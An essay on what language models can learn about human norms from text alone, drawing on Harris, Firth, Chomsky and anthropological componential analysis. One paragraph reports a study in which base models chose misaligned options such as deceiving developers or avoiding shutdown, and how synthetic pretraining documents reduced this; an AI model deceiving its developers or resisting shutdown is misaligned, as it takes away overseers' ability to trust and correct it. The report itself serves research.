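# What learning from text alone can and cannot recover about human norms

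## What does it mean to learn a norm from text alone?

Learning a norm from text alone means learning a community's standards of behaviour from its writing, without taking part in the activities they govern. A child learns that people keep quiet in libraries by making noise in one and getting glared at, whereas a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has to learn this from sentences about libraries.

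In the mid-twentieth century, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth tried to describe language by where its elements occur, and research from that period showed what this method captures and what it misses. Language models learn from the same kind of evidence, but far more of it. Do the earlier findings help predict which human norms and values a model can learn from text, and do recent proofs and experiments support those predictions?

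### Distribution and prediction

Distributional learning is learning from patterns of occurrence in language alone, with no access to the situations in which people used it. A word's distribution is all the surroundings in which it occurs in a body of language. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that *cat* and *dog* both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Words that often occur in the same surroundings tend to have similar meanings, so a learner can infer meaning from surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, imagine a reader who knows the word *hard* but has never met *difficult*. The reader sees *difficult* used of steep hills and of decisions, where *hard* is also used, and can guess that the two words mean something similar without being given a definition.

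A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens that came before. After "so long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Training works like a guessing game. Developers feed in running text, the model makes its prediction at each position, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. The usual measure of error at position $t$ is

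$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the actual token. If the text goes on with *all*, the error is 0.82; if it goes on with *that*, 2.53. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

If a text predictor learns norms at all, it does so because encoding what a text is about helps it predict the next words. A model predicts *flowers* better after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies if its internal numbers somehow encode what those things are. Similarly, it will continue "He lit a cigarette in the maternity ward and the nurse" better if it encodes something about hospitals, smoke and how nurses are likely to react.

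Next-token prediction counts as distributional learning because the only evidence in the text is which tokens occur in which contexts. Older distributional models gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so *mouse* had the same list whether it meant the animal or the computer device, whereas newer models compute a new representation from each context. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a neural network's dimensions do not straightforwardly match distributional properties, although there is evidence that word2vec, an early neural model of word meaning, encodes distributional patterns implicitly. For the question about norms, how a model represents words internally probably matters less than the evidence it was trained on.

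### Which models learn from text alone?

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin show an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation of the text, since lists of exercises look like that.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example instructions with good responses. They then collect pairs of responses, have people or another model choose the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Many also train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

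When raters choose between two responses, they judge the model's own output, which plain text does not do. A rater who rejects a rude answer is disapproving of it, which is fairly close to how people teach each other norms. So when an assistant gives a tactful answer about smoking near a baby, the tact may come from millions of web pages or from paid raters' choices, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

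Base models give a cleaner but still imperfect test. Developers filter out toxic and low-quality pages before training, and authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of what remains. The boundary between training stages has also blurred. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, mixed multiple-choice questions into the last part of base training to familiarize their models with the test format.

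A photograph of an ashtray on a café table is evidence about smoking that nobody had to put into words, and many current models learn from pictures and sound as well as text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.5 came closer to the average American rating of everyday behaviours than any of the 555 human participants did, and credits statistical learning over language alone. But GPT-4.5 was a post-trained assistant, and GPT-5, which was tested in a follow-up, also processes images and audio. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what such systems can predict, but much weaker evidence about where the ability came from.

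### Norms, habits and values

A norm is a shared standard for how to behave in a kind of situation, upheld by approval and disapproval. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, stress that a norm in this sense is not a statistical average of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives two examples of the difference. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so brushing is a habit rather than a norm in this sense. Among the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a kill. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found very few, yet a norm of reciprocity explains why the hunters hid. Text might be better evidence here than a count of behaviour, because people write about excuses and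 evasions that the count leaves out.

Psychologists call what people usually do the descriptive norm and what people think one ought to do the injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the two in a hospital car park. They tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched from hiding to see whether returning drivers littered. Disapproval of littering was widespread throughout, but the researchers varied the state of the floor, either cleaning it or strewing it with rubbish. Drivers littered 41% of the time on the dirty floor and 11% on the clean one. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their attention to the floor, the rates were 54% and 6%.

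Written language mixes descriptive and injunctive norms without labeling them. If *he* often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, a model will come to expect male professors, which reflects who appears in the text and has no bearing on who ought to be a professor. Researchers can also confuse the two kinds of norm. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested models on claims that members of some group *have* a certain human right and on matching claims that they *should have* it. They counted failures to affirm either claim as errors of bias, and found far fewer with *should*. But a model that rejects "poor people have the right to own property" could be reproducing a prejudice or correctly describing conditions in some countries, so only the *should* version tests the injunctive norm cleanly.

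A value is something people consider worth pursuing or protecting, and one value may support many norms. Concern for other people's health supports banning smoking in cafés, covering one's mouth to cough, and staying at home with flu. Someone who learned these as three unrelated rules would be surprised by a rule against vaping. Research on language models often defines values more narrowly. *Value Drifts* (2025) treats a model's values as the latent positions behind its answers to questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. Those positions are worth measuring, but valuing health also involves acting to protect it.

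### One remark, several messages

Suppose someone says, "You're not supposed to smoke here." The sentence literally means that a rule forbids smoking in this place, but what the speaker conveys depends on the occasion. The speaker may be informing a newcomer who is looking for his lighter, or reproaching a man who is already smoking beside a pram. A friend may say it to warn a smoker that the manager is coming, without disapproving at all. Two smokers standing among cigarette ends under a "No smoking" sign may say it to each other as a joke.

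Pragmatics covers how situation and shared expectations turn literal meaning into what someone conveys. Communicative intent is what the speaker means to convey or bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) describes Paul Grice's test, which helps separate what someone says from what they merely imply. A speaker can cancel an implication without self-contradiction. Someone who says "You're not supposed to smoke here, but go ahead, nobody minds" withdraws the reproach but still affirms that the rule exists. They also report an injunctive norm that has lost most of its force, which a reader of only the first half of the sentence would miss.

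A listener tells the reproach from the warning by using extralinguistic context, which is everything that bears on the utterance but is not itself language, such as the pram, the manager's footsteps, and the speaker's face. A learner with only text never gets this context directly, but it does get descriptions of it. A novelist may mention that the speaker was grinning, and a forum user may explain at length why the remark was so annoying. One of the main disputes is over how far descriptions can stand in for situations.

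### Four ways to recover a norm

The claim that a model has "learned" the smoking rule could mean any of four things, and a learner can achieve one without achieving the next.

A learner trained only on text may be able to predict people's judgments. When asked how Americans would rate smoking in a hospital ward on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9, it gives a number close to the real average. Strimling and colleagues measured this ability and explicitly distinguish it from human-like understanding. A learner could do well here merely because *hospital* and *no smoking* often appear together in text.

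A learner that relies on wording fails when a small change in wording changes the meaning of a case. "The patient smoked in the ward" and "The patient smoked in the yard" differ by one letter, but in many hospitals only the first describes an offence. The learner can also fail when the wording changes and the meaning barely does. "He had a crafty drag beside the incubators" shares almost no words with the first sentence but describes much the same wrong. Average scores can hide this weakness, because most of the hospital cases in a test may be violations, and a learner that labels every cigarette near the word *hospital* a violation will score well.

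A learner that can always tell the hospital ward from the yard may still misunderstand what people intend. When a porter tells a patient "You're not supposed to smoke here", he may be scolding the patient or warning that the doctor is on her way. The learner may also misunderstand motives. A patient who missed the sign and one who enjoys defying it have broken the same rule, but most people would treat them differently.

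The last part of learning a norm is acting on it. Many smokers can state the rule and capture the porter's tone exactly, but still light up. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of social psychology finds only mixed evidence that people's beliefs about what they ought to do influence their behavior. Often the belief that matters is about what *other* people think they ought to do. Some language models now work as agents that can place orders and send messages. An agent planning a party in a non-smoking hall would act on the rule by not ordering ashtrays.

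The four do not build on one another in order, though. A lifelong non-smoker complies with every smoking ban without having heard of most of them. Developers could probably train a model to refuse all requests that mention cigarettes, but this would not make it any better at working out where people may smoke.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values. Much of this work relies on human judgement in the form of ratings, example answers and written principles, which is expensive to collect and often contested. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) points out that pretraining has already shaped a model's behaviour before post-training begins. Developers don't need to reteach what the model has learned from text, but they need other sources, such as raters, images or experience with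 consequences, for what text cannot teach.

There is some reason to think that models learn many moral judgements from text alone. Alizadeh and colleagues had four base models label moral claims without any human labels, using an algorithm that searches for mutually consistent labels that predict one another well. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced everyday moral judgements, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time, about as well as, or better than, those from models the researchers had trained on human labels. If that holds widely, part of the job is to draw out judgements the models have already learned. But agreement with crowd labels is the first of the four achievements, and even there text may leave gaps. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports both failings after comparing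 recent models with ratings from 90 societies.

Whether a model can learn conduct from text is more contested. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that pretraining produces a jumble of perspectives with no commitment to any of them, and that post-training may come too late to instil one. Tice and colleagues found that text can push conduct in a particular direction. They trained base models from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure making up about 1% of the text. The share of misaligned choices, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 9% on questions about the kinds of situation the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which they had generated no documents. In both cases the model was choosing between two written options, which is quite different from acting on one.

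## What did structural linguists find that distribution reveals and misses?

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure founded structuralism, which defines each element of a language by its relations to the other elements. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) gives the example of French *mouton* and English *sheep*, which can refer to the same animal. English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, so *sheep* has a narrower meaning than *mouton*. Anthropologists later applied structuralism to culture. In the United States, Zellig Harris looked for a way to establish the relations between linguistic elements from recorded language alone.

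### Harris's method

Harris started with a corpus, a body of recorded utterances, which he first had to divide into units. Speech is a continuous flow of sound, but people write it down with a small alphabet, which Harris took to show that a few discrete units are enough to represent it. To find the units of sound, he used a "pair test", in which native speakers say whether they can tell two stretches of sound apart. So even Harris based his analysis on speakers' judgements, though only about sounds, which he thought easier to control than data on meaning.

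To find larger units, he looked at how predictable each sound is from the ones before it. Few sounds can follow *libr-* in English, but almost any can follow *library*, and such a jump in the number of options marks a likely boundary. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, note that developers now use closely related methods to split text into tokens.

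Next he compared environments. An element's environment is the other elements around it in an utterance, and its distribution is the total of its environments. Elements go into the same class if their distributions are "in some sense the same". Mickus, in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, illustrates the grouping with the sentence "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM". In a large corpus, little besides the days of the week will fill that gap, so the days form a substitution set. The analyst can then treat *university* in "The university is closed this Wednesday" and *library* in "The library is closed this Sunday" as having the same environment, and put those two words in a set of their own. Each round of grouping makes more environments comparable in the next.

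Harris observed that words that differ more in meaning often differ more in distribution too. In his example, *oculist* differs more from *lawyer* than from *eye-doctor* in both respects. The invented sentences below illustrate the comparison.

| Environment | oculist | eye-doctor | lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have an appointment with my ___ | yes | yes | yes |
| The ___ sent us a bill | yes | yes | yes |
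| The ___ tested her eyesight | yes | yes | no |
| The ___ prescribed new glasses | yes | yes | no |
| The ___ drafted his will | no | no | yes |
| The ___ cross-examined the witness | no | no | yes |

*Oculist* and *eye-doctor* share all four of their environments, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share two out of six. In a passage that *Distributional Semantics* (Lenci and Sahlgren) reproduces, Harris calls *oculist* and *eye-doctor* synonyms and says that *oculist* and *lawyer* differ in meaning roughly as much as their environments differ. An analyst can make these comparisons without knowing what the words refer to. Harris made an exception for sentences that contain both synonyms, such as "*Oculist* is an old-fashioned word for *eye-doctor*", which becomes false if the two words are swapped.

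Martin Joos, another American structuralist, went further in 1950 and defined a word element's meaning, for the linguist's purposes, as the set of conditional probabilities of it occurring with all other elements. A language model estimates something very close to this when it predicts the next token.

In *A minimalist program for linguistics*, Nevin reread Harris's writings and found a lifelong concern with meaning, though textbook histories often say he ignored it and hoped for a mechanical procedure that turns a corpus into a grammar. Harris described language from within because any description of a language has to be in some language, so the linguist cannot work from outside language altogether. He accepted that a speaker's choice of words may be "due to meaning", but expected those choices to show a distributional regularity as well.

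This thesis is encouraging for learning norms from text. If people disapprove of smoking near babies, words like *glared* and *selfish* should appear more often around their sentences about it than around their sentences about smoking on a balcony. But Leonard Bloomfield, the main influence on Harris, had pointed out that a language can convey only those meanings that attach to some formal feature. A norm that doesn't affect anyone's wording therefore could not be learned from text.

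Much of the evidence that the method works came later, with computers. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reviews work from the 1990s in which the psychologist Nick Chater and colleagues tried a version of the method on 2.1 million words of speech to children. For each of the thousand most common words, they counted how often each of 150 very frequent words appeared within two words of it, then grouped words with similar counts. The groups closely resembled nouns, verbs and other familiar categories, and some were narrower. One contained foods together with *playdough*, which reflects that small children often eat playdough but not that they aren't supposed to.

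### Where the method fell short

Harris denied that linguistic form matches "some independently discoverable structure of meaning" one to one. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, a close reading of Harris and Firth, cite his example "bumped into a pole", which a speaker can say, in the same words and order, after a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person. A capital letter separates the two meanings in written English, but more often a reader has to rely on the next sentence, which might mention a dented bumper or a Polish cousin. Harris limited an environment to a single utterance, so a reader of whole pages has more evidence than an analyst following his definition. Even whole pages may not be enough to interpret "You're not supposed to smoke here", since a writer can report the remark without making clear whether it was a reproach or a friendly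 warning.

Opposites are a different problem, and probably a worse one for norms. *Good* and *bad* both fit "That was a ___ idea" and thousands of similar gaps, so a simple distributional model puts them close together, much as it does with synonyms. Sahlgren defends the method on the grounds that it is meant to discover similarity, that people easily rate words for similarity without further explanation, and that the procedure gives the analyst no prior reason to treat synonyms and opposites as separate categories. That is a fair defence of a linguist's tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a remark was *polite* or *rude*. A learner that has grouped these two words has learned that both judge manners, but not which one is the criticism. People apologise for having been rude and hardly ever for having been polite, so a learner could separate the pair if it gave enough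 weight to such contexts, which takes much more than counting nearby words.

Harris also assumed that his corpus came from a uniform dialect, and wrote in 1951 that in most cases this "presents no problem". The sociolinguist William Labov, who recorded how New Yorkers talk, disagreed. He found so much inconsistency in most individuals' speech that he considered a consistent speaker impossible and a consistent community implausible. Labov argued that this variation is systematic, and that describing it requires facts Harris had ruled out, such as a speaker's class, race and role in the conversation.

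The objection applies to norms almost unchanged. Suppose that half the writers in a corpus take their shoes off at the door and the other half would find it odd to be asked to. Pooled counts will then suggest a single community with a mild preference for removing shoes, and no such community exists. Researchers can reduce the problem by dividing a corpus by date, region or online community and comparing the parts, a strategy that Brunila and LaViolette call comparative stratification. But they have to know where to divide it, and that information usually comes from outside the text.

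### Firth and the context of situation

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the sentence that computer scientists quote most often about distribution and meaning: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". He meant it more narrowly than they usually do. He was describing collocation, the tendency of particular words to occur together, which he considered only one "mode of meaning" among several.

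Firth's analysis began with the "context of situation", an idea he took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. He said linguists should consider together the people taking part, what they say and do, the relevant objects, and the effects of what they say. For the remark about smoking, these include the porter and the patient, the six words themselves (all that Harris would have had), the lit cigarette, the sign on the wall, and whether the patient puts the cigarette out.

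Firth's student T. F. Mitchell carried out the most thorough study of this kind, on the language of buying and selling at markets in Cyrenaica, now part of Libya. He related what traders and customers said to where and when they said it, what they were doing, their attitudes, and their trades, class and education. Firth was vague about how to apply his concepts and never published a full statement of his theory, which is one reason Harris's approach dominates in computing, despite Firth's slogan.

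It is unclear how much a text-only learner loses on Firth's account. By "context of situation" he meant a type of occasion rather than a single moment, and people can describe types of occasion in words, though Firth also recommended adding pictures to definitions. Harris granted that the situation helps listeners with meaning, but added that beyond the immediate situation words are "on their own". He has a point about writing, since someone writing a letter of complaint can't gesture at the overflowing ashtray and has to mention it. Written text may therefore contain more of the situation than a transcript of speech does, but only the parts the writer thought worth including.

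### Chomsky's objection

Noam Chomsky, who had written his doctorate under Harris, attacked the statistical study of grammar in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, and presumably nobody had ever said either, so a statistical model of what people have said would rule out both for the same reason. But English speakers hear at once that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical can't be the same as being statistically likely.

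Chomsky also objected to the aim of finding a discovery procedure, which he said must be "a practical and mechanical method for actually constructing the grammar" from a corpus (quoted in Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026, *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*). He thought this was far too much to ask of a theory of language, and that it should only have to provide a way of choosing between grammars that linguists have already proposed. Most American linguistics departments came to agree with him, and distributional statistics went out of fashion there.

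The argument from unseen sentences works against a model that only counts strings of words, but not against one that groups words into Harris's classes. Such a model can distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from its reverse, because only the original follows a common English pattern (adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb).

The distinction between likely and grammatical has held up better. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect. For example, they test whether a model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet". Futrell and Mahowald report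 that GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few sentences of this type.

Researchers need to take the same care with norms. People probably write "Sorry I'm late" much more often than "I arrived eleven minutes early", but that doesn't show whether they approve of being late or early. A model may well have learned which one people approve of, but researchers can't find that out by comparing the two sentences' probabilities.

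Vázquez Martínez and Yang ask whether language models are discovery procedures after all. They took recorded conversations between twelve mothers and their two- and three-year-olds and had 45 models choose between *the* and *a* wherever the child had used one of them. They measured whether speakers combine both articles freely with nouns, and whether they switch articles from one turn to the next about as often as adults do among themselves. A child who hears "I'll make you a gate" may keep the article and answer "Found a gate", but other exchanges require a switch. The children met both standards. No model trained on a comparable amount of data did, but two trained on vastly more data did. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that text in bulk can teach some of the workings of conversation along with the grammar, though this required more data than any child could take in.

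### From word counts to composition

Psychologists and engineers took up distributional analysis after linguists had dropped it. Latent semantic analysis, which Landauer and Dumais presented as a model of word meaning in 1997, starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It then compresses the table to up to several hundred dimensions, keeping those that capture most of the variation. Two words that never share a document can still end up close together if they occur with similar words elsewhere. On synonym questions from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, the method scored 64.4%, about the same as applicants to American universities whose first language was not English.

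The 2013 model word2vec learns by prediction instead. It trains a small neural network to guess a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the list of numbers (the vector) that the network has settled on for each word. Arithmetic on these vectors works surprisingly well:

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

The distributional models that came before language models were better at detecting that words are related than at identifying how. *Car* is related to both *street* and *automobile*, but only *automobile* means nearly the same thing. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that all of these models did much worse on ratings that distinguish such cases.

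The bigger gap was composition, the way a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together. Adding up the word vectors for "the nurse scolded the patient" gives the same total as for "the patient scolded the nurse". Rules of conduct depend heavily on composition. Changing "unless" to "if" in "Visitors may not smoke unless they are outside" turns a rule that allows smoking outside into one that forbids it there. In the early 2010s several groups tried to build composition in by hand, treating some words as vectors and others as operations on vectors, but this proved unworkable at scale.

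Modern language models handle composition, though no one built it in. Their representation of a word depends on what came before it, so they represent *patient* differently after "the nurse scolded the" than at the start of a sentence. Experiments can test whether they rely on grammatical structure or a shortcut. To turn "The man who is smoking is a porter" into a question, an English speaker moves the second *is*, the verb of the main clause, not the first. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recall that in 2018 McCoy and colleagues found an older type of neural network learning a rule based on position in the string. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the structural rule. Other researchers have altered models' internal representations of grammar and observed changes in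 the output, which are harder to attribute to a shortcut.

### Do language models vindicate distribution?

Futrell and Mahowald think that the success of language models partly vindicates the distributional approach. People had long thought that distributional methods could not handle composition, but these models learn from distribution and do handle it. Someone who worked on distributional meaning or neural networks in the 1980s could feel proved right by a modern model, while a follower of Chomsky could not, because nobody built the models on Chomsky's theories. Futrell and Mahowald don't regard this as proof, since the models may succeed because they have learned the structures that Chomsky's school describes. If so, Futrell and Mahowald would count that as a striking victory for the school.

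Johan Bolhuis and three other linguists and cognitive scientists reject all of this. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), they call language models "useless for linguistics". They argue that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and that these structures determine meaning. Children develop this system from very little input, whereas language models need enormous amounts of data and analyse only the strings of words that remain once a speaker has flattened the structures into sound or writing.

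Their main evidence concerns "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on the linear order of words in ways that no human language's rules do. Bolhuis and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned English written backwards about as well as ordinary English. But Kallini and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, trained GPT-2-style models on a range of altered Englishes and found every one harder to learn than the original. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and the informatics researcher Jeff Mitchell reply that several were only slightly harder, and that the hardest consisted of randomly shuffled words, with no structure to learn. It is also unclear whether people are so different from models. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one.

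This argument matters little to the question about norms. A learner that could have learned backwards English equally well may still learn English, along with what English speakers write about smoking. It would matter if language models formed no structures that determine meaning, as Bolhuis and colleagues claim. They infer this largely because the models are probabilistic and learn from strings. But children also receive a stream of sound rather than diagrams of sentence structure, and a system that outputs probabilities can still represent hierarchy internally. The results on question formation also count against their claim.

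Linguists who favor statistical approaches raise a more awkward objection. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues agree that much of language consists of recurrent patterns and that models are very good at finding them. But they object that children learn what words mean by interacting with people, which includes working out what the other person is looking at and trying to do. Some patterns in text may be by-products of this interaction. Futrell and Mahowald reply that too little interaction is a limit of present research, not one in principle. They may well be right, but a model that learned by interacting with people would no longer be learning from distribution alone, so its success couldn't settle what distribution can teach.

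### The distributional paradox

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call the remaining puzzle the distributional paradox. If understanding words depends on having a body and contact with the things words refer to, models that have neither should not do nearly as well as they do. Someone who knew English only through word2vec and heard "Look, a cat!" could go from *cat* to its nearest word, *cats*, then to *felines*, and back to *cats*, but could not connect any of these words to an animal. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable raises a similar worry.

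They tentatively answer that critics and enthusiasts have both confused two things a model might describe. One is the set of concepts in a person's head, which lets that person recognise a cat. The other is the community's shared pattern of using words. Each speaker has encountered part of this pattern, and it lets speakers understand each other. Distributional models describe the shared pattern. Expecting them to explain how somebody picks out the cat on the mat is like expecting a theory of airflow to explain how engineers design aircraft. The pattern is so informative because generations of speakers with eyes, hands and social needs have shaped the language to suit themselves, making it partly "grounded by proxy".

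Some evidence fits this account. Studies have repeatedly found that language and perception carry much of the same information. The account also predicts that a model could get better at capturing text while getting worse at matching how individual people process language, and Oh and Schuler reported such a case in 2023. But "partly" is vague, because the account does not specify in advance which parts of experience have affected usage.

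A model of public usage is better suited to norms than to physical things such as cats. A cat exists whether or not anyone mentions it, but a norm consists largely of shared expectations, approval and disapproval, and people express much of that in words. Such a model could therefore come close to the norms that a community states, though it reveals less about what one speaker meant by a particular remark. The community here is the people who wrote the training text, which is how Contreras Kallens and Christiansen explain why language models tend to reproduce the cultural biases of American English.

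## What happened when anthropologists applied the method to culture?

In 1947 and 1948 an American research programme sent 41 researchers to the islands of Micronesia, in the hope that officials who understood the islanders' cultures would govern better. One of them, Ward Goodenough, went to Truk (now Chuuk) to study social behaviour and religion. He picked up the language quickly, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), and later co-wrote a dictionary of it.

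Goodenough defined a society's culture as "whatever it is one has to know or believe" to behave in ways its members accept. He based this definition on the problem a newcomer faces in learning how to behave without giving offence. Describing a culture is then much like writing a grammar, except that the description should let a foreigner produce conduct, rather than sentences, that natives accept. The definition covers norms as well as more ordinary knowledge, such as what to call one's relatives, which is where Goodenough started.

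### Sorting relatives by their features

In 1956 Goodenough and Floyd Lounsbury independently published accounts of componential analysis, a method that defines a word by the few features that separate it from related words. Linguists already described sounds this way. For example, *p* and *b* differ mainly in that the vocal cords vibrate for *b*. In *Kinship Terminology As A Deictic System*, a critical history of this research, Horsten notes that Lounsbury drew on Harris's work and compared classes of relatives to the sounds of a language.

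The analyst begins by listing the relatives a term applies to. For *uncle*, these include mother's brother, father's brother and father's sister's husband. The analyst then looks for what these relatives have in common and, more importantly, what separates them from the relatives other terms apply to. Goodenough concludes in his encyclopedia article *Componential Analysis* that an uncle is a male relative, two degrees of genealogical distance away, outside the direct line of descent, and in a senior generation, with any link by marriage also in the senior generation. He checks the definition by changing one feature at a time. Changing the sex gives *aunt*, changing the distance gives *great-uncle*, and changing the generation gives *nephew*. Putting the relative in the direct line gives *grandfather*, and putting the marriage in the junior generation gives *wife's uncle* or *husband's uncle*.

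Anthony Wallace and John Atkins published a simpler analysis in 1960. It separates fifteen English kinship terms by sex, generation and lineality. Lineal relatives are a person's ancestors and descendants. With co-lineal relatives, such as brothers and uncles, one person's ancestors include all of the other's. Cousins are "ab-lineal" because each has some ancestors the other lacks.

| Generation | Lineal | Co-lineal | Ab-lineal |
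|---|---|---|---|
| Two above | grandfather, grandmother | uncle, aunt | cousin |
| One above | father, mother | uncle, aunt | cousin |
| Same | (the speaker) | brother, sister | cousin |
| One below | son, daughter | nephew, niece | cousin |
| Two below | grandson, granddaughter | nephew, niece | cousin |

The two words in each pair differ in sex. *Father* differs from *uncle* in one feature, lineality, and from *aunt* in two, lineality and sex. For simplicity, Wallace and Atkins counted great-uncles as uncles.

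These analysts had better evidence than Harris allowed himself. They knew which person each word referred to, and they could ask a speaker whether it would be wrong to call somebody an uncle. They still left out a lot. *Father*, *dad*, *daddy*, *pop* and *old man* have the same position in the table, but people may well disapprove if a son calls his father "old man" at a funeral. Wallace and Atkins recognised the problem and suggested several ways round it but didn't settle on one.

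Componential analysis could still uncover rules that were far from obvious. On Moala, an island in Fiji, people use kinship terms that seem to suit a society divided into two intermarrying halves, but Moala has no such halves. Goodenough found that the terms depend on whether the number of certain sex differences and marriages in the chain connecting two people is odd or even. Moalans don't need to trace the whole chain. If two people have a relative in common, they can combine the "odd" or "even" of each person's link to that relative, much as odd and even numbers combine in addition.

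The terms are a poorer guide to whom a Moalan may marry. The rule is to marry someone in the category *davolaqu*, which includes the children of one's mother's brother or father's sister. But Moalans may not marry a real first cousin of this kind. They can also turn a *wekaqu*, a category that includes a man's sister, into a *davolaqu* by tracing the relationship through a different route, and they arrange to have many more *davolaqu* than *wekaqu*. A learner who had mastered the terms would therefore get the marriage norm wrong for first cousins, and would not know that people get around it by reclassifying more distant relatives.

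### God's truth or hocus-pocus?

In 1964 the anthropologist Robbins Burling objected that nobody had considered how many different analyses could fit the same set of words. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Take *father*, *mother*, *son* and *daughter*, and suppose that two yes-or-no features have to separate them. Sex and generation will do it. But one could also put *father* with *daughter* and *mother* with *son*, and this peculiar division works just as well when combined with either of the others. So there are three possible analyses of four words. More generally, for $2^k$ words and $k$ yes-or-no features, the number of analyses is

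$$\frac{(2^k)!}{2^k \, k!}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to assign words to combinations of features. Dividing by the denominator removes the duplicates that come from swapping "yes" and "no" or listing the features in a different order. Eight words have 840 possible analyses, and sixteen have about 54 billion.

This is the simple case. Burling also considered words with two meanings, features with more than two values, combinations that no word fills, and features that add nothing new. Horsten reports that including these makes the possibilities practically infinite.

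Most of the alternative analyses are as silly as putting fathers with daughters, but some are serious. In 1964, A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade analysed English terms and grouped *brother* with *father* and *son* as "direct" relatives, whereas Wallace and Atkins's table groups *brother* with *uncle*. Both analyses assign the right English words to the relatives they cover, but they could lead a learner to different conclusions about other matters. For example, a newcomer who learns that a patient's father may visit the ward at any hour might extend this permission to the rest of the father's group. The newcomer would then admit the patient's brother under Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, but not under Wallace and Atkins's.

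Burling also challenged the broader claim that componential analysis reveals how people think. He asked whether an analyst discovers something that exists in speakers ("God's truth") or only makes up rules that happen to work ("hocus-pocus"), and he leaned heavily towards hocus-pocus. He criticised Charles Frake's analysis of the disease terms of the Subanun, a people of Mindanao in the Philippines. According to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, a collection of article summaries, Burling would not rule out hundreds of other possible analyses until Frake presented the whole system and explained how he had chosen his own. He thought anthropologists should settle for rules that predict which word people apply to which thing.

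### The defenders' replies

The linguist and anthropologist Dell Hymes replied that the number of possible analyses matters only if all are equally likely. An analyst has to find the questions that members of the culture themselves ask when they sort things, and this rules out most of the alternatives. Burling accepted the clarification. Kirk and Boyd later showed how much a restriction can reduce the number of possibilities. A language could divide brothers and sisters among terms in 4,140 ways, but in only 146 if each term must have a single definition that joins features with "and", never "or". The 23 Polynesian languages in their sample used just five of those. Kirk and Boyd were counting possible systems of terms, not rival analyses of one system, but restrictions probably reduce the number of rival analyses too.

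Hymes's reply works much better against the silly analyses than against the serious ones. English speakers ask whether a relative is a man or a woman, and nobody asks whether a relative belongs in a group with fathers and daughters. But they can reasonably group a brother either with a father, as close family, or with an uncle, as someone outside the direct line.

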